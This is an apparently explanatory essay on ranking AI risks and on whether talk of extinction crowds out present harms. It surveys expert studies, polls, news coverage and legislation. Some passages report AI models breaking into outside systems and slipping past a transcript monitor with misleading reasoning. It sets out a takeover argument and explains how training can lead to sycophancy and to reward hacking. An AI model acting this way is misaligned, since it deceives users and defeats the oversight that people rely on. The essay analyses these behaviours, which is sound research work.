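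Swoboda and colleagues think the later opportunities are weak because a superintelligent system could earn money, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself before anyone switched it off. But they define superintelligence as being far more able than people in almost every area, including planning and persuasion, so it isn't surprising that such a system would escape. Their reply gives little reason to think that a system only somewhat better than people, or better only at some things, could do the same.

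They think the earliest opportunity, deciding not to build such a system, is more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous model in advance and agree not to build it. When an open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. More recently, several companies backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

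The record of noticing and stopping misbehaviour is mixed. AISI detected its incident through security monitoring and ended the runs within about an hour of the alert. Anthropic didn't discover until August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, and its first search had missed the case. In Anthropic's test of a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look like a permitted simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but the models in Anthropic's incidents weren't trying to hide, and one that tried might be much harder to catch.

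### Where the word still fits

AI habits that conflict with human wishes are no longer speculative. Several companies' models have them, although Opus 5.5 showed little sign of them in AISI's tests. Ordinary mistakes in setting up tests have also repeatedly given models the opportunity to act on them.

AI's capability to take control is partly speculative. Models can break into real systems, deceive strangers and speed up the development of their successors, but nobody has shown that they could overpower a society that was trying to stop them. A lasting failure to correct them is the most speculative step, because none of the incidents described here is known to have involved people trying to stop a system and failing. But nobody had tried to stop the four attacks Anthropic found while they were happening, because it discovered them only by searching the records of finished runs. It's equally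 speculative that an AI would seek power over people, though a sufficiently capable system might take over without wanting power if it pursued an ordinary task recklessly enough. Gordon's supporters can still call the final outcome speculative, but some of the steps towards it have already been observed.

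## How to rank risks that differ in likelihood and size

A speculative danger can still deserve priority over a certain one if it is large enough and people can do something about it. To compare the two, a government needs the rule that Gordon's article lacks. The usual starting point is expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. A government that took this advice literally could spend most of its budget on a risk it had no means of reducing. It would do better to compare policies:

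priority of a policy = (p × H × s) ÷ C

Here p is the probability of the harm, H is its size in money, s is the share of the expected harm that the policy would remove, and C is the policy's cost. The policy's tractability is s divided by C, or the share of the expected harm it would remove per unit of cost.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are purely illustrative. AI is certain to cause 250 billion dollars of lost income, and policy A would prevent 20% of it, a benefit of 50 billion. Policy B costs the same but concerns a catastrophe valued at 100 trillion dollars. It would cut the chance of that catastrophe by a tenth, for instance from 5% to 4.5%. Its benefit is

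p × 100 trillion × 0.1 = p × 10 trillion dollars

which equals A's 50 billion when p is 0.5%. If the catastrophe is more likely than that, B is the better use of the money, even though it will most likely turn out to have made no difference.

Now suppose B cuts the chance by only a thousandth. Its benefit falls to p × 100 billion dollars, and it beats A only if the catastrophe is more likely than not.

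| Chance of catastrophe without B | Benefit if B removes a tenth | Benefit if B removes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5% | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $5,000 billion | $50 billion |

Tractability matters as much as probability because the formula multiplies them. A tenfold overestimate of what a policy can achieve distorts the result as much as a tenfold overestimate of the danger. Yet the public argument is mostly about the danger. People repeat numbers like Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, but his remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is just as relevant to deciding what to fund. If nobody knows what would work, another million dollars of research may remove very little of the risk. The same test applies to policy A, since a harm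 can be certain and still be hard to reduce.

### What the formula leaves out

A government can compensate people for lost wages, though late and imperfectly, but it can't compensate the dead. If later taxes could restore 150 of the 250 billion dollars to those who lost them, postponing A would do less harm than the formula implies, whereas postponing B might mean losing everything. But some present harms also last. A graduate who never gets a first job in her profession may earn less for decades. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues called the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are well placed to capture its benefits. Governments therefore have a reason to act early on any harm that is hard to undo, including some that worry Gordon.

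The formula also gives each dollar lost the same weight, whoever loses it. A thousand dollars means more to a clerk than to a rich shareholder, so a government might give poorer people's losses three times the weight. If all of A's benefit went to poorer people, its weighted value would rise to 150 billion dollars, and B would rank higher only if the probability of the catastrophe were above 1.5%.

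Measuring the size of a harm also requires deciding whether to subtract other people's gains from the losses. Another surveyed expert, quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000 a year, who lose a year's work to AI. Together they lose $10 million, even if the rest of society gains more. A government that looked only at total income would then see a net benefit, so anyone who shares Gordon's concern about inequality has to count the designers' loss separately.

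The benefit of removing a harmful system also depends on what would replace it. An expert in the same survey gave the example of a statistical estimate that overstates kidney function in some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, abolishing the estimate might save few of them.

Money already spent on a problem usually reduces what the next dollar can do. Suppose each 10 million dollars removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first 10 million removes 10% of the original risk, but the eleventh 10 million removes only about 3.5%. Hendrycks made this kind of point when he remarked that others were already dealing with misinformation and malicious use. He did not claim that those harms were small, and such a comparison goes out of date as attention shifts.

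Future generations are the hardest omission to correct. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who might have been born later, it is far larger than 100 trillion dollars. Economists often discount future losses. At 3% a year, a loss a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of the same loss today, but at 1% it counts for more than a third. Some philosophers cited by Thorstad don't think adding people with good lives makes the world better. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. These philosophers could still prefer B, because 100 trillion dollars is only about 12,000 dollars for each person now alive.

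### What 272 experts expected

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities have to come from people's judgement. Saeri and colleagues collected such judgements in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all of them. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the kinds they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

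For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They used the usual threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, and also counted less tangible harm on that scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible and cost-effective efforts.

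Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, causing harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, then power centralisation at 18.0%. The experts put competitive dynamics (a race between companies or states) at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%.

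Mitigation reduced every risk, but by different amounts. The table's figures for false information after mitigation and for environmental harm under business as usual come from PPC Land. The other figures come from Saeri and colleagues, who list the four largest falls. Inequality is not among them, so the table shows its fall as an upper limit.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with mitigation | Fall from business as usual, in percentage points |
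|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 9 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 5 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 8 at most |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | 9% | 8 |
| False information | 7% | 6 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 10 |

Two more categories bear on Gordon's argument: the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes homogenised culture in its definition of the first. With mitigation, both had a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, since neither was among the five risks that stayed above 10% and no risk fell below 5%.

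The experts thought that, with sensible measures in place, inequality would be more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their judgment counts against the assumption that present harms are certain but modest and that only runaway AI could be catastrophic.

### Why 11% against 9% doesn't decide the order

A two-point gap is small for estimates like these. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Different groups of experts also judged the two risks, with 66 claiming knowledge of inequality and 125 of misalignment. If the first group was slightly more pessimistic in general, that alone could explain the gap.

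The percentages after mitigation are also a poor guide to where to act, because they show the danger left after the obvious measures, while the formula uses the amount those measures removed. Competitive dynamics is tied for last place in the table, yet mitigation lowered its percentage as much as that of any other risk. If every measure cost the same, the experts' answers would be a reason to favour spending on competitive dynamics, and possibly on misalignment ahead of inequality.

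But nobody knows what the measures would cost, or even what they were. Saeri and colleagues described mitigation only briefly to avoid steering the experts' answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert assessing inequality might have imagined retraining, and another a large redistribution of income. The biggest falls also tended to occur where the risk started high and had more room to fall. The researchers did not measure tractability, so their results provide a probability and a rough size for the formula, but not the share of the risk removed or the cost. This is the study's most serious limitation for anyone choosing between policies.

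Even the size is very rough, because the catastrophic level covers everything from a loss of 100 billion dollars to human extinction. In a large economy, 100 billion isn't much. If AI caused the whole shortfall in young Americans' jobs in the ADP payroll data, their lost pay could be as much as 0.6% of national income, or about 180 billion dollars a year in an economy of 30 trillion. A slump in graduate hiring could therefore count as a catastrophe on this scale, even though it would be far less serious than a pandemic. The published percentages also don't show how each risk is spread across the range. The 11% for inequality may consist mostly of outcomes near the bottom, while the 9% for misalignment may include more of the worst ones.

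Saeri and colleagues also rank the risks by average severity, which gives vast losses little weight. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the method with a risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30% of minor (2), 30% of substantial (3), 15% of severe (4) and 5% of catastrophic (5). Its average severity is 2.55, and the catastrophic level contributes only 0.25 of that, about a tenth. If each level is counted at the bottom of its dollar range, the expected loss is about $5 billion, and more than 99% of it comes from the 5% chance of catastrophe. A risk certain to destroy $50 million would score 3 and rank higher, even though its expected loss is a hundred times smaller.

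Slow cultural loss has the opposite problem, because the scale can barely measure it. The severity table published by MIT FutureTech covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, discrimination, democratic norms and privacy, but not creativity. An expert who feared that novels and songs would become duller would have had to express this as lost money, or as something like the breakdown of truth and trust. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture the thresholds for a security disaster than for gradual social change. This may help explain why overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only twentieth by severity. The problem is smaller for inequality, since people can at least state lost wages in dollars.

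The five-year horizon leaves out both the slowest cultural harms and any takeover after 2030. The researchers' categories can also split one danger into several. Loss of control could fall under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics, and manipulation under false information, disinformation or fraud. This makes each part look smaller, but adding the parts together isn't safe either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

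### Whose probabilities to trust

The experts in the Delphi study work on AI risk, and some of them volunteered, so they may be more worried than most. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference comes from the definition of a catastrophe, which was about 800 million deaths in the tournaments and one million in the Delphi study. But specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting world events, usually ones that can be checked within a few years.

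Forecasters can also misjudge how fast AI improves. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. How much such a mistake should change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on the reason for the estimate. A superforecaster who thought disaster unlikely because powerful AI was decades away now has good reason to raise her estimate, but one who thought people would keep control of powerful systems has little reason to change hers. A single missed forecast is also weak evidence about how accurate forecasters are in general.

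Personal estimates can also change in an evening. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after an hour-long talk and discussion about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%. AI specialists who were asked a similar question in 2023, without the condition about companies, gave a median answer of 5%.

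People who go to a talk with that title are not typical, and the rise in the median exaggerates how much their estimates changed. They chose from broad ranges, 61% didn't change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The people who changed their minds had heard arguments but no new evidence about how AI systems behave.

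Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. Thorstad sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive.
4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people.
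5. This ends in the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. If every step is given 80%, the result is 26%. At 60% it is about 5%, and at 40% it is 0.4%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore produce final estimates that differ more than sixtyfold. The product also covers only this route, and an AI could cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

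Policymakers only need to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the threshold. If policy B removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.5%, so people who put the probability at 5%, 26% or 70% should all choose B. If B removes only a thousandth, the threshold is 50%, and of the three, only the person who puts it at 70% should choose B. A government in that position might learn more from research into whether B works than from another survey about how likely catastrophe is.

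### Tiny chances of vast losses

Some critics reject this way of choosing because a large enough loss can outweigh any other, however unlikely it is. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. At 10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth 80,000 trillion dollars, and the version of B that removes a tenth of the risk would beat A even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 160,000. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further. Governments might then neglect every ordinary problem to address whichever threat someone claimed would cause the largest loss.

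Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise a reward big enough to outweigh his doubt. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, though they disagree about why.

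One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but the result then depends on the length of time considered. A 1% chance of disaster over ten years is only about 1 in 365,000 on any given day, so a government that decided day by day and ignored chances below 1 in 100,000 would never act on it. Another answer is to cap the value of H, but then deaths beyond the cap would not count. It seems better to distrust the probability estimate itself. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion, yet when the loss is vast enough, that difference can determine how the risk ranks.

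The objection is weaker against the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe, because a 5% or 9% chance is well within the range that governments routinely deal with. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, including American guidelines for dam safety. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger on these grounds first has to show that the estimates are far too high, which requires returning to the evidence about loss of control.

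The objection is much stronger against individual policies. If the danger is 5% and a policy removes a thousandth of it, the policy has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the difference. The chance that a seat belt will save someone on a particular journey is even smaller, but researchers have compared millions of journeys with and without seat belts. Nobody can do that for a policy against AI takeover, so even the direction of its effect may be uncertain. A slowdown that only the more careful companies observed might lower the risk by a thousandth, or raise it by a thousandth by letting a careless competitor get ahead. If these outcomes were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero, however large the catastrophe.

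## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

A government has to choose between inequality and extinction only if the two compete for something scarce, such as money or parliamentary time. The distraction argument assumes that they do, and Swoboda and colleagues set it out as two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It also lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at AI that doesn't exist yet.
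2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.

For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT, which excited investors and alarmed other people at the same time, is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of catastrophe. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk.

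Executives are prominent in the debate about extinction, but they were already powerful before it began. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms. They regard such lobbying as ordinary behaviour for profit-making firms, and think that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating now.

Researchers found little sign that companies steer public discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, for example, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The researchers' argument is less convincing now, because the heads of three AI companies warned in September 2026 about what future systems might do.

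In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't fixed and worry about one danger from a technology may lead people to look for others. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data would reduce a present harm but might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

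These objections show that critics haven't proved their case, not that they are wrong. The formal version of the critics' argument also includes claims they don't need. A critic could drop the claims about hype and executives and still argue that legislators have spent time on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on wages. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) To settle the matter, researchers have to measure what talk of catastrophe might displace. The evidence on public concern is much better than the evidence on news coverage, lawmakers' time or money.

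### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports on three online experiments run with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

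Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group. The figures for the earlier experiment come from the first experiment for capability and from the second for likelihood and impact.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
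|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers applied a stricter test, which the labels in the table follow. The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests distraction, and it narrowly failed this test. In the third and largest experiment, the corresponding change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, judging from the published significance level. A fall as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely,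 although the third experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because the participants were all American and rated every statement instead of one.

Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Arvind Narayanan, who had helped write one of the objections to the 2023 extinction statement, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that campaigners on the two sides had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

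Fear of extinction may also be too weak to displace concern about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

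The result was presumably unwelcome to the researchers, who want the public to demand stricter rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe. It is only partly good news for Gordon's supporters, because inequality also did poorly. The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show how many people would act on any of them, or whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to sign a petition about jobs.

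Public opinion may have changed since then. In a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults in mid-September 2026, reported in Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Nearly half wanted a pause in developing advanced AI. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier polls in which about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, so the autumn's warnings may have changed fewer minds than the coverage suggests. The polls' questions differed too much for a close comparison.

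None of this research shows what happens in a parliament. A survey participant can rate every danger at 10, but a committee with 20 days for hearings has to divide them. If it spends six more days on extinction, it has six fewer for something else, which might be wages or rural broadband. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than watching weeks of television news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

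### News coverage

Before autumn 2026, catastrophe didn't dominate news about AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles that news outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, which includes inequality and cultural loss, and 31.1% mentioned malicious use, which includes disinformation and targeted manipulation. Only 20.0% mentioned the safety and failures of AI systems.

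Even that 20% overstates the coverage of catastrophe, because the category includes ordinary unreliability. In left-wing American outlets, coverage in this category was mostly complaints that AI works badly, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Journalists neglected overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency, at 9.3% across all six countries. These figures come from free articles, and the researchers collected only about a sixth of the ones they had identified. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) similarly found that three leading American dailies wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures.

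Researchers need to follow attention over time to tell whether one topic displaced another, because a ranking of topics can't show this. Grunewald made an early attempt in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it. He compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings about extinction and found that interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics had grown. Copyright was a possible exception. Searches for it also rose, but his statistical model suggested that they would have risen slightly more without the warnings. The model relies on the doubtful assumption that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, and people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI. The possibility still deserves further study because copyright is one of the few protections that writers and illustrators have.

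September 2026 brought a much bigger burst of coverage. Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026) describes how fears about AI led the evening news on American television on 14 September. By the end of the month, a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that nearly every news website and cable show had taken up the story. He thought the warnings distracted from job losses and the environmental damage caused by data centres. He may be right about the volume, but both accounts come from critics of the coverage, and neither counts stories about other harms. If newspapers ran the extinction stories in place of sport and celebrity news, coverage of harms such as lower wages did not suffer. Researchers could check whether it did by extending the work of Allaham and colleagues to the end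 of 2026.

### Lawmakers' time

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk, argue that talk of this risk is already shaping policy. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission made Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, chair of a working group on its code of practice for AI. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, helped draft the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed.

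Policymakers have listened to people who fear catastrophe, but Bareis and colleagues don't identify a measure on present harms that failed as a result. Some of their examples also fit poorly. They count Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump as a case of existential-risk thinking joining with political power, yet Trump has dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

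American states have recently legislated on both catastrophic risk and other harms. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Over the same year, state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California's legislature also passed measures on workplace surveillance and on digital replicas of performers, listed in Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026).

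Governors signed such bills despite the autumn's warnings. Newsom signed several on children's safety on 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, and one on automated dismissals on 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots and children in late October. That same month, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of adults.

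This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governors sign bills at the end of a long process. California's legislators had finished by 31 August, before Coxon posted anything, and New York's had probably passed their bill by then too. The warnings' effect on lawmakers' priorities will become clearer in 2027, when most legislatures reconvene and members decide which new bills to write.

In Congress, whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms may depend on how members organise their committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after winning both chambers in November, Democrats promised oversight of AI companies, data centres, surveillance, chips and elections. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, while incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A single committee would have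 to divide its hearing days between extinction and wages. If the existing committees keep their powers, the labour committee could hold hearings on entry-level jobs whatever the others were doing.

### Money

A donor who pays for research on loss of control takes money from other work on AI only if she would otherwise have paid for that work. If she would have bought malaria nets instead, her donation reduces funding for malaria prevention rather than for campaigns about wages and copyright.

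Grunewald found no shortage of money for present harms in 2023. That August, months after the first warnings, the Ford Foundation gave 1.33 million dollars to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's previous grant to the League, in 2021, was 0.57 million dollars over a longer period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than 200 million dollars for work on AI's current harms, without setting a timetable. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so Grunewald's check came too early to detect a slow shift in their priorities.

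Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) gives a much larger but less reliable figure for the other side. It claims that a network backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is preparing to spend over 1 billion dollars in 2026 on AI safety, policy and advocacy. Townhall is a conservative site that opposes new regulation, and it gives no breakdown. If the figure is roughly right, donors probably spend more on catastrophe than on present harms. That would still not be evidence of displacement, because we would not know what Moskovitz would have funded instead.

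### Whether companies spread the fear on purpose

Critics such as Ball and Lennard suspect that the industry promotes talk of catastrophe because it benefits from such talk. This claim about motive could be true even if the distraction argument were false, and vice versa. A company could try to distract people and fail, or it could crowd out other concerns with a sincere warning.

Some evidence supports the suspicion. Mondaq reports that within weeks of the industry's calls for a slowdown, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. A company could believe its own warnings and still prefer to write its own rules, but if it feared a race it couldn't quit by itself, it would have good reason to ask for binding rules.

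On the other side, Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises an analysis by MIT Technology Review, which points out that telling customers your product may be catastrophic is not an obvious marketing strategy. The warning might still impress investors, who could take it as a sign of the product's power. According to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares warned of existential risks. That proves little either way, since companies selling shares must disclose risks and their lawyers tend to list every possible one.

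Companies' actions on regulation are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk, and Newsom cited the burden on AI companies as one reason for his veto. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep its staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted regulators to worry about catastrophe would have little reason to do that. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention several new super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, set up to help candidates who are inclined not to regulate AI.

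Some executives have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about the future. His position suited Meta, which faced a possible law on catastrophic risk. Warnings about the future might likewise suit a company facing lawsuits over its chatbot.

Conservative critics make nearly the opposite accusation. Bonilla and Townhall think alarm about AI is meant to bring about regulation, because new rules would protect the largest companies from competition. This is at least possible, since a safety rule that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm earning $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. But the theory holds only if the big companies want the rules, and so far they have mostly fought them.

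Companies can also weaken rules on present harms more directly, by helping to write them. After a 13-year-old in Colorado who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, her mother campaigned for laws to protect minors. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have helped draft many of the resulting state bills, and that some of those now in force exempt most of the popular chatbots. Lobbyists did this without relying on fears of extinction, even though the subject already had the public's sympathy.

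Part of the dispute may be about who gets listened to. People who campaign against hospital infections rarely complain that talk of surgical errors is a distraction, because they usually care about both, and a scandal over one helps them with the other. With AI, the people worried about bias and the people worried about extinction have mostly belonged to separate groups that distrust each other. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that the group worried about extinction was right, and ministers and journalists may then listen to that group on everything else.

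This would help to explain why the argument persists despite thin evidence of lost attention. It also gives the critics a more reasonable motive than jealousy. A campaigner who thinks extinction is a fantasy doesn't want ministers to take advice on wages from people who believe in it, and she may fear that joining them will make her own cause look foolish if the danger never appears. Governments could avoid much of this rivalry by asking labour economists about wages and asking people who test models about loss of control, regardless of which group is in the news.

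## Whether manipulation and loss of control share a cause in training

Consulting different experts on different harms makes most sense if the harms have different causes, an assumption behind the fourth premise of the case for present harms. One argument against that premise is that the same fault in training could lead to both manipulation and loss of control. A company can't easily measure whether an answer did a user any good, so it trains AI on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a thumbs-up or a test score. Training then favours whatever raises the proxy, including behaviour that benefits nobody. In a chatbot, the result can be sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an agent, which carries out tasks by itself, it can be reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task, for example by breaking rules to pass a test.

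### How ratings can select a harmful answer

Suppose users tell a chatbot they want to put their savings into a friend's business. The chatbot can give an honest answer that points out the risks, or a flattering one that praises the plan. Four in five users slightly prefer the honest answer, and the rest strongly prefer the flattering one. The table gives each group's rating out of ten and the true benefit of each answer, with harm as a negative number.

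| Users | Rating of honest answer | Rating of flattering answer | Benefit of honest answer | Benefit of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (80%) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Susceptible (20%) | 2 | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5 | −2 |

The developer sees only the ratings, and flattery earns a higher average rating than honesty, although most users prefer honesty and flattery helps nobody. Under the standard formula for preference training, one round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.6/β), where 0.6 is the difference in average rating and a smaller β lets the model change faster. If β is also 0.6, each round multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model that starts by flattering 5% of the time will do so 51% of the time after three rounds and over 95% after six. Over those six rounds, the developer would see the average rating rise steadily from 6.03 to 6.57,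 while the average benefit fell from 4.65 to −1.69.

A model that can tell the two groups apart can raise its average rating further, to 7.4, by flattering only the susceptible users. This raises the average however few users are susceptible, whereas flattering everyone raises it only when more than one user in eight is susceptible.

The same thing can happen to an agent that writes software. If a faulty test rejects every correct program but passes one that only prints the answer the test checks for, training on the test scores rewards the agent for cheating.

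### The GPT-4o update

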